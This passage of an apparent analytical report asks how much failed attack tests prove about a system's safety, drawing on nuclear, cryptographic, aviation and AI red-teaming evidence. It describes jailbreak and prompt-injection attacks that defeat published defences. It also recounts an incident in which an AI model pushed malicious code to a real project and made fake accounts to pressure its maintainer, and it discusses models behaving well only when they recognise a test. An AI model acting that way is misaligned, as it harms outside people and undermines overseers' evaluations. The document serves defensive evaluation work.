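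The fourth step assumes that the reviewer knows pA and pB, but in practice the reviewer only has beliefs about them, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the safety requirements, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they did not, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. The averages are about 0.0011 and 0.011, and multiplying them gives a risk of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But calculating the risk in each case and then averaging gives about 10⁻⁴, roughly eight times as much.

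Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance, C, for mistakes that affect both systems, and cautiously assume that any such mistake makes the shutdown fail. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a limit recommended for shared faults in British civil nuclear systems. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The total can't fall below 10⁻⁵ however good A and B become, just as a better risk estimate can't remove the chance of a flawed argument.

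They also describe a method that doesn't require independent beliefs, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a reviewer is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is, the reviewer can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, which is a lot of doubt about a claim of such a low failure rate.

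### What an attacker changes

All these failure rates are for demands that arise in ordinary operation, not for inputs that an attacker has chosen.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a program has a particular flaw. If the flaw exists, a random input triggers it with probability 10⁻⁹. Over a million random inputs, the chance of triggering an existing flaw is about 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³, so the total risk is

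```
0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵
```

Now suppose an attacker studies the program and finds the flaw half the time when it exists. The risk is

```
0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
```

This is 500 times higher, although the program is the same. The gap depends heavily on how rarely ordinary inputs trigger the flaw:

| Chance that a random input triggers an existing flaw | Risk from a million random inputs | Risk from the attacker |
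|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.005 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |

The attacker's column is constant because it describes an attacker who reads the code or reasons about the design. An attacker who could only try inputs at random would do worse against rarer triggers. But a skilled attacker who finds only 1% of existing flaws would still bring the risk in the middle row to 10⁻⁴, ten times the risk from random inputs. Making a flaw harder to trigger by accident therefore does little against skilled attackers, while reducing the chance that the flaw exists helps against both accidents and attacks.

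The same change weakens the two-channel bound. If an attacker can choose a demand that makes system A fail, pA becomes 1 and the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², the chance that B is imperfect. A's good record no longer lowers the bound, which then depends only on the argument about B.

Some security specialists object to assigning probabilities to attacks, because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the attacker may know what will happen next, but the defender doesn't, and probability describes the defender's uncertainty. They also show that an attacker's chance of success depends on whether redundant defences share a defect. The internet's address system relies on 13 root servers, any one of which can keep the service going. Disabling all 13 takes 13 times the effort of disabling one if the attacker has to guess a separate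 password for each, but hardly more effort than disabling one if they all share a defect.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, therefore measure attacks by effort instead of time. They study a motor controller that sends its signals over three encrypted channels. An attacker can record a few messages and then spend years searching for the keys elsewhere. The chance of finding a given key rises in proportion to the number of keys tried, so an attack takes more effort if each channel uses a different key. But different keys help little if the attacker already knows of a serious weakness in the encryption product. The claim "finds the flaw half the time" is therefore incomplete until the reviewer specifies what the attacker knows and how much effort they can put in.

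### Where the chance of a flaw comes from

One source is the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for a method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If the reviewer starts with no opinion about the method and each use is an independent trial, the chance that the next one succeeds is

```
(n + 1) / (n + 2)
```

By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in ten trials give an 11/12 chance that the next trial will succeed, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Lowering that to one in 1,000 would take 998 successes in a row. There have been far too few searches for faults in verified software to support a figure that low.

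Ord and his co-authors look at errors in science more broadly. One study of medical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. This is a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. A machine-checked proof should contain far fewer errors, but these figures make it hard to defend a claim that a long argument checked by hand has only a one-in-a-million chance of error.

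Independent review can lower the estimated chance of a flaw. If an argument has a 1% chance of a flaw and a reviewer who would catch 70% of flaws finds none, the chance falls to about 0.3%. A second reviewer with the same training may miss the same flaws, so a second clean review should lower the estimate by less. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders specifically to find flaws in a safety case. They also had language models play a panel of experts and estimate probabilities, partly to make the estimates reproducible. But a panel can give the same wrong answer each time, particularly if its members are all language models.

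These methods rely heavily on judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for the chance that a simple, thoroughly verified system is imperfect, but they admit that nobody had experience assessing such numbers.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

An engineer who leaves the chance of a flaw out of a safety calculation, even for the reasonable purpose of avoiding guesses, has in effect set it to zero, which is also a guess and the least plausible one available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before the launch. When people must choose and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough estimates.

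The reply is strongest against someone who presents 10⁻⁹ as the actual risk, and weaker against an engineer who gives no number but insists on a backup system, because that engineer already takes seriously the chance that the argument is wrong. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit on software errors because no method could produce trustworthy numbers. They object that the software still needed a very low failure rate, and that certification relied on good practice, which couldn't show that the software had achieved that rate.

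A rough number can still be useful if the conclusion holds over a wide range of values. Ord and colleagues test their method this way. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ is right, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

A reviewer of the program in the attacker example could do the same. Suppose the chance of a flaw is between 0.1% and 5%, and the attacker finds an existing flaw between 10% and 90% of the time. The risk is then between 0.01% and 4.5%. If the most risk the company can tolerate is 0.0001%, the program fails across the whole range, and if it is 10%, the program passes. If the limit is 1%, the decision depends on where the true values fall within these ranges, so it is worth gathering evidence to narrow them.

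## How much an unsuccessful attack test proves

An attacker's chance of finding an existing flaw also determines how much a failed attack proves, so a reviewer needs a way to estimate that chance.

### Zero harms in 520 prompts

In the simplest attack test for a language model, testers send it a fixed list of prompts and count the harmful replies. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 prompts. Suppose none of them gets a harmful reply.

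Doctors face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained what doctors can conclude from such a record. If each operation goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with the record, about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can therefore claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

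Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI. For 520 prompts the upper limit is

```
1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%
```

or about one harmful reply in 174. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass this test 59% of the time, because 0.999^520 is about 0.59. The table shows how often a model would pass with no harmful replies at all.

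| True rate of harmful replies | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but far too few to reliably detect one that occurs once in 10,000. Even if a harm occurs only once in 1,000 prompts, an attacker who sends 3,000 similar prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

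### The likelihood ratio of a null result

To update a belief, a reviewer also needs to know how a safe system would have done on the test. Let q1 be the chance that the test succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. An unsafe system survives one trial with probability 1 − q1, and n independent trials with probability (1 − q1)^n. The same reasoning gives (1 − q0)^n for a safe system. Dividing the first by the second gives Kaur's formula for the likelihood ratio of n failures:

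```
[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n
```

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. These three cases use Kaur's illustrative values. The last column assumes that the reviewer initially put the chance that the system was unsafe at 50%.

| Test with no success | n | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Chance the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
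| List of prompts | 520 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 44% |
| One expert campaign | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% |
| Five expert campaigns | 5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 | 12% |

The single campaign provides more evidence than the whole list, which would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. The attackers in the last row are just as good at breaking unsafe systems, but they break safe ones nearly as often, so when they fail, it is probably just bad luck. Five of their failures provide slightly less evidence than the one failure in the row above. To interpret a failed attack, a reader needs to know how often the attack succeeds against both safe and unsafe systems.

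Kaur calls a system "safe" when its risk is acceptable, even if it isn't zero, so an attack can still succeed against it. In the first row, the safe model gives a harmful reply once in 2,000 prompts. A grading program that marks harmless replies as harmful can also raise q0.

A structural claim is simpler because it rules out the failure mode completely. If testers check every apparent success by hand, q0 is zero and the likelihood ratio is (1 − q1)^n, which for a given n depends only on q1.

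This also limits Kaur's surprising result that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. Kaur compares a model with a harm rate of 1% to one with half that rate. Over 520 prompts, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the safer model, and a single harmful reply still provides 2.8, since the other model should have produced about five. But if the claim is that something cannot happen, one confirmed success disproves it.

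### What counts as one trial

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent. On a fixed list, each prompt is roughly one trial, but many prompts are rewordings of each other. Suppose the prompts come in families of 25, and replies within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction that Kaur uses then reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones.

An adaptive attacker's whole campaign is one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts uses each reply to choose the next prompt. If the expert is wrong about where the system is weak, all 100 may fail for that one reason. A second trial requires another attacker to start without seeing the first one's results.

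Counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial can make a failed campaign look like much stronger evidence against a flaw than it is. Suppose an expert's campaign finds an existing flaw half the time and q0 is zero. The failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Counting its 100 prompts as separate trials, each with a 5% chance of success, would give 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Kaur considers this the most likely way for people to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour.

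Separate campaigns can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose five teams each find 90% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all five miss a flaw is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But if they all know the same techniques and miss the same 10% of flaws, the chance is one in ten, and adding more teams like them doesn't lower it. The specialists who failed to break SIKE for 11 years shared this kind of blind spot.

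### Measuring q1 with a positive control

To estimate q1, testers have to run the same procedure on a positive control, such as a model that they know can produce the harmful output or a copy of the software with a planted flaw, because the failed test alone doesn't reveal it. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a null result provides three bits of evidence or none.

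Testing a team on a few planted flaws gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. If the team finds ten out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation that gave the surgeon's upper limit. The cautious likelihood ratio for a structural claim after one failed campaign is then about 0.26, and ten controls can't justify a much stronger claim.

The control also has to be as hard to break as the real system. *Claudini* (2026) cites results from AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break defences for image classifiers. In those results, the best agents had success rates of 75% on defences written as exercises and 21% on defences from real research. A company that measured q1 on the exercises would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.25 for an agent's failure, but on realistic defences the ratio would be 0.79.

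Kaur considers q0 even harder to measure, because measuring it requires a system already known to be acceptable. If testers can't estimate q0, they can use its highest plausible value to avoid overstating what a failed attack proves.

### Schneier and the cipher nobody could break in 40 hours

The best-known argument for attacking first comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". Schneier notes in *Schneier's Law* that the idea is much older. In 1864, the computing pioneer Charles Babbage complained that everyone with a moderate knowledge of deciphering believed they could create a cipher that no one else could solve.

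Designers who attack their own work have a low q1 because they have usually blocked every attack they could think of. Their failure to find another is weak evidence of what other people will find. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented a cipher he thought even intelligence agencies couldn't break. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

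Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than at the start, because he now had a written analysis to show to customers and a cipher whose flaws were harder to see.

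A simple calculation supports Schneier. After three broken versions, a reviewer might give the fourth a 95% chance of being flawed, or odds of 19 to 1. If 40 hours of work would find an existing flaw 70% of the time, finding none reduces the odds to 5.7 to 1, which is still an 85% chance of a flaw. The 70% figure is probably too high. Each repair removed a flaw that this team could find, so any that remained were probably harder for it to find.

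Schneier doesn't object to breaking and repairing a design. Most good cryptography developed that way, but in public and with far more effort than a consultant can make in a week. The encryption method RSA, for example, had survived 20 years of analysis by 1999.

Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, argued that an unclaimed prize for breaking a product does not prove the product is secure, although companies sometimes advertise it as proof. He objected that the contests are generally unfair, that nobody controls the analysis and that prizes are rarely a good incentive. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, adds that a successful attacker may keep quiet until the product is on sale, when the flaw is worth more. This lowers q1 directly. If an entrant had a 50% chance of finding the flaw and a 40% chance of reporting it once found, the organisers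 would hear of it only 20% of the time.

Schneier's point is strongest where the only reason to trust a design is that nobody has found an attack, as with a new cipher. It applies less directly to an argument that covers every possible input, such as the one for the heating controller's output limits, because that argument doesn't depend on its author's ability to imagine attacks. The author can still miss a false premise.

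### Twelve defences that passed their own tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent demonstration that testing a defence against weak attackers gives misleading results. It covers 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce something it is supposed to refuse. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

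Two of the defences emphasise the user's real request in the model's instructions. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for the standard attacks and 96% for the adaptive one. Some defences held up better, but only somewhat. The detector PIGuard, for example, let through 71% of attacks.

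Attackers also did better when they knew how a defence worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this design succeeded 76% of the time. One who knew the design added a note telling the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising the text, and succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the participants together succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%. Comparing hundreds of people with one program is hardly fair, but the people showed that every case was breakable, so the group works as a positive control for the program. If the program had attacked one of these cases and failed, the likelihood ratio would have been about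 0.31, which is useful evidence against a flaw but far from ruling one out.

The study doesn't show how often developers' own tests are wrong in general. A defence that fails its developer's tests rarely gets published, so the 12 defences in the study came from a group that had already passed. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. All 12 defences rely on how a model behaves, so the results aren't direct evidence about gates written in ordinary code.

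An unsuccessful attack can prove almost nothing about a defense. Even an attack labeled adaptive may be weak, and the one used on Progent did worse than the standard attack. Nasr and colleagues say that an unsuccessful test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that it counts as evidence only if the testers tried as hard as they could.

### AI systems as attackers

Since then, AI systems have made skilled attacks easier to carry out. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code could read the code of three defences, work out their hidden assumptions and write attacks that targeted them, raising attack success by up to 50–60%. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

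*Claudini* had AI agents develop the attack methods. The agents could see more than 30 existing methods and their results, and had full access to the models they practised on. Against a version of Meta SecAlign, their best method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method. Against a model that OpenAI designed to screen out dangerous requests, the agents raised the success rate from 48% to 80%. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. *Claudini* argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

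In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI attackers against two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on several Chinese models. With one attempt at each new task, their attackers succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method.

An upper limit on the success rate of attacks can be calculated correctly and still mislead, because it covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. Mao and colleagues tested Claude Code running the model Kimi K2.6 on 56 tasks, and three of the five rival methods never succeeded. Zero successes in 56 gives an upper limit of 5.2%, but their own attackers succeeded on 10 of the 56 tasks, or 18%.

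A null result goes out of date because, even if the system has not changed, the attackers it will face are better than the ones who tested it. A report of a failed attack should therefore give at least the date, the attackers' methods and what they knew about the system.

If an old attack stops working after an update, the weakness may be gone, or the attack may no longer fit the updated system. To help tell these apart, Mao and colleagues also have their attackers record why each attack worked, what condition it needed and what evidence would refute that explanation. Testers can then check whether the condition still holds, which is close to checking a premise of a structural argument.

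### When the system may be the attacker

An AI agent can choose to do something dangerous even when no outsider is attacking it. In a test of that risk, the agent itself is the possible attacker, and it may not try to attack. The DeepMind safety case had the same weakness.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do the work. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so a reviewer shouldn't count those refusals as trials.

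A model may also notice that it is in a test. The best evidence on this comes from an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

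In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios of this kind and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
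| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no practical way to carry out the attack, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

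Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and they also attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

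Suppose a dangerous model recognises a test 90% of the time, never attacks when it does, and attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't. Its overall attack rate is then 6%. If whether it recognises the test in one run is independent of the other runs, the chance of seeing no attacks in 100 runs is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%, so a clean result is still strong evidence of safety.

But the runs may share some sign that they are tests, such as the way the simulated websites respond. A model that notices this sign will behave well in all 100 runs. The whole evaluation then provides about as much evidence as one campaign, and a dangerous model passes it about 90% of the time. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, which lowers a reviewer's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to only 47%. Another 1,000 runs with the same sign would hardly lower it further.

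Asking a model what it would do isn't a good substitute for testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's working notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every run, even though an interview would have given a reassuring result. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

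Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may treat attacking a fake target as harmless. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as made up in 89% of runs, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

These problems affect claims about what a model will choose to do, but testers can avoid most of them when the claim is structural. If a sandbox is supposed to keep an agent off the internet whatever the agent does, human attackers can take the agent's place and try to get out. Testers can also plant holes in a copy of the sandbox to see how good the attackers are at escaping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) acknowledges that test environments must prevent harm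 however the models behave. In July, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so nothing in the test's design kept Mythos 5 away from the maintainer.

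## Deciding whether an attack test can be left out

A company can nearly always pay for one more attack test, so someone must eventually decide when the argument for a system is good enough without one. Written rules in aviation certification allow a proof to replace certain tests, while those in security certification require, at the highest level, both formal evidence about the design and a serious attack.

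### What a proof can replace on an aircraft

Airliner software has to meet a standard called DO-178, which requires engineers to show that the finished program meets its requirements and handles abnormal inputs. For decades they did this mostly by testing. The current version, DO-178C, came out in 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that lets engineers replace some of the tests with formal analysis.

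Airbus had begun earlier, by agreement with the certification authorities. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs in critical software for the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. A unit test runs one small function on selected inputs and checks the results. For a unit proof, an engineer first specifies in logic which inputs are permitted and what the outputs must satisfy. After someone writes the function in C, a tool tries to prove that the code meets this specification for every permitted input. Because the proof applies to the C code, Airbus also analyses the machine code to check that the compiler preserved the proven properties. Even with this extra work, unit proofs took less effort than unit tests, largely because they make maintenance easier.

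Dassault-Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, has flight control software that relies on a few hundred conditions, mostly that some number stays within a range. Testing what happens when a condition fails would have been costly and inconclusive, so engineers had instead argued by hand that no input could make one fail. The company then tried replacing this manual argument with proof tools. Tracking the range of each number through the program settled about 85% of the conditions, and theorem provers settled the rest.

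Airbus kept its tests of the assembled software. The requirements at that level were in ordinary language, which a proof tool can't use, and the tests also covered timing and hardware. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who were helping to draft the supplement, wrote in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that "testing will always remain mandatory" for the machine code that actually runs. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) confirms that formal methods do not change what engineers have to show about that code.

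Engineers who rely on tests have to measure which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. This measure doesn't apply to proofs, so the supplement requires engineers who replace tests with proofs to show that a proof covers each requirement and that its assumptions hold. They also have to show that the requirements specify an output for every input, that no output depends on an input it shouldn't, and that they have found any dead code. Engineers still do part of this by hand. Moy and colleagues point out that formal methods can't find every missing requirement, and that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code.

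### What security certification demands

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard that governments use to certify security products, define seven levels of assurance. The table shows what five of them require.

| Level | Evidence about the design | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | Basic design | Basic |
| EAL4 | Modular design and source code | Enhanced-basic |
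| EAL5 | Semi-formal design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | The same, plus a formal high-level design | High |

Developers never get a weaker attack test by supplying better evidence about the design. At EAL7, independent testers also have to confirm all of the developer's own test results, while at lower levels they can check a sample. One good reason to attack a product with this much formal evidence is that its detailed design is only semi-formal even at EAL7, so the code may contain faults that the formal work never covered.

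### Whether anything is looking for the faults

The two sets of rules differ mainly because the software faces different conditions. Anderson and Needham write in *Programming Satan's Computer* that most engineers program "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by chance, while security engineers program Satan's, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

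One of their examples is a large British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, which let cash machines check the PIN while the bank's main computer was busy overnight. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief discovered that he could replace the account number on his own card with someone else's and withdraw that person's money using his own PIN. Wear and scratches would almost never turn one customer's number into another's valid number, so the bank could have run the system for years without seeing the fault.

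Proofs of a flight computer's small parts and tests of the whole computer are a reasonable basis for trusting it, because hazards like turbulence and worn sensors aren't deliberately chosen to make it fail. A smart card may end up with someone who is looking for an input it mishandles, and its certifiers have to assume it will.

When there may be an attacker, aviation applies a separate security standard, ED-203A in Europe and DO-356A in the US, which requires "refutation". Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, explains that ordinary verification tries to show that a system meets a security requirement, while refutation tries to show that it doesn't. The standard counts formal proofs as refutation, along with penetration testing and fuzzing. Butcher recommends combining methods, such as fuzzing the parts of an application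 that are hard to prove correct. The standard gives no guidance on how much refutation is enough, which a UK aerospace working group listed as a gap. DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator, describes the underlying risk assessment as weighing how bad the consequences would be against how hard the attack is.

### Accept the argument, always attack, or attack the premises

People who would accept a good argument without an attack test can point out that a failed attack adds little to it. If a proof covers every input and reviewers have checked its assumptions, a red team attacking the proved code is only sampling cases the proof has already settled. In the searches of verified software, nobody found code that broke a property its developers had proved. If careful design is what makes a system safe, as Feakins and colleagues argue, engineers might do more good by spending the money for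 another attack campaign on shrinking the trusted base, which helps against attackers unlike any red team.

The first reason to always run an attack test is that a safety argument can rest on assumptions nobody wrote down. Reviewers can check only the assumptions they know about, but an attacker can exploit one without being aware of it. Experts had accepted the arguments for Wi-Fi encryption and quantum key distribution, and outsiders still broke both. Developers also have commercial reasons not to look too hard for faults, and AI is making attack campaigns cheaper. But nobody seems to have counted how often attacks on carefully reviewed systems find serious faults, which is the evidence needed to answer Herley's objection.

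The external review of DeepMind's safety case is a good example of attacking an argument's premises without attacking the model. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm to compare with DeepMind's account. Two of them went through every step of the argument listing defeaters, and the team also wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion. This is how they found the weak premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Three months of trying to jailbreak Gemini would probably not have exposed it, because the fault was in the reasoning about the model.

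Much of the disagreement depends on three facts about the particular system, one of which is how complete the list of premises is. A guarantee can be true and still leave out something important, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Under the protocol, an AI agent pays using a mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised, which nobody can alter unnoticed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested prompt injection against a shopping agent built on the protocol, points out that the signature does not protect the reasoning that produced the mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists what shapes a mandate before anyone signs it, including product catalogues, tool results and messages between agents. A validly signed payment can therefore be for something the user never wanted.

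Reviewers can roughly estimate how many premises are missing by having two people list them separately. Suppose Ann lists 20, Ben lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. Ben found 12 of Ann's 20, or 60%. If he finds 60% of premises in general, there are about 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing. The true number missing is probably higher if Ann and Ben have similar training, because they will tend to overlook the same things.

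The disagreement also depends on how skilled the available testers are and whether anything in the system's environment searches for faults. The case for an attack test is strongest when skilled testers are available and the system will face real attackers.

Attacking the premises seems the best default, because it puts effort where the argument could be wrong. But if the system will face real attackers, at least one campaign should let testers attack anything, not just the listed premises.

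### Five questions to ask in order

1. Does the claim survive worst-case substitution, so that it still holds if the untrusted component is hostile? If it doesn't, it depends on how that component behaves, and the reviewer needs behavioural evidence. The developer may be able to narrow the claim until it survives.
2. Does each premise have its own support? The right support depends on the premise. Code can have a proof, a detector needs a measurement, and a setting needs someone to look at the running system. A mathematical assumption may have only years of failed attacks behind it. The first thing to test is any premise that rests on the developer's word.
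3. Will anything search for flaws? If not, the reviewer can usually leave out the attack test and rely on checked premises and ordinary tests, as aviation does. The searcher need not be a criminal. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted may search for faults in the proof checker, and an agent that meets a blocked action may look for a way round it.
4. Is the chance of a flaw small enough for the stakes? The reviewer should multiply the chance of a flaw by the chance that an attacker finds it, and compare the result with the most risk anyone would accept. If even a pessimistic estimate is below the limit, the test can be left out. If the estimate is far above the limit, the developer should change the design, because failed attacks lower the risk slowly. Getting from a 1% chance of a flaw to one in a million would take 14 independent failures by teams that each find half of all flaws.
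5. Could a test change the decision? A test is useful if a successful attack would lead to a repair or a cancelled launch, or if a failed one would bring the risk below the limit. If the company will launch whatever the testers find, or the testers lack the skills to examine the doubtful premise, the test is a waste of money.

Sometimes the answers call for a test that is too dangerous to run on the live system. AIA's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Subcommittee Testing White Paper 2021* (2021), from a US aerospace trade body, raises this problem for aircraft that already have a safety certificate. Testers can attack a replica or a single component instead, but either choice adds a premise to the safety argument. A replica has to match the real system in every way that matters to the attack. Testing one component can miss faults in how the parts work together, such as the key reinstallation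 flaw in Wi-Fi. Testers can partly make up for this by starting the attack inside neighbouring components, as the attackers did in the camera compartment of DARPA's helicopter.

### An agent that pays invoices

The company whose AI agent pays invoices through a gate claims that no payment goes to an account outside its supplier list and none exceeds $5,000, whatever the language model requests. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a real design of this kind, the Open Agent Passport, developed by a company Uchibeke founded. Ordinary code checks each request against a signed policy and blocks any request that breaks a rule.

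The company's claim holds under worst-case substitution because a hostile model can only make requests. In a public contest run by Uchibeke's company, some participants put fake tool results in their messages to make it look as if the agent had already verified the recipient. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that when the company replayed these attacks on 14 models without the gate, they fooled seven. With the gate, none of the attacks worked, because the gate checks the actual recipient and ignores the conversation.

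The claim depends on several premises. Uchibeke lists three: the software around the model calls the gate before every action, the gate's code applies the policy correctly, and the signing keys are safe. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) adds that a mistake in encoding or units can make a payment differ from what the agent intended. For the invoice agent, a reviewer might write:

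| Premise | How it could be false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the gate | The agent can also open the bank's website | Give testers the agent's permissions and have them try to pay another way |
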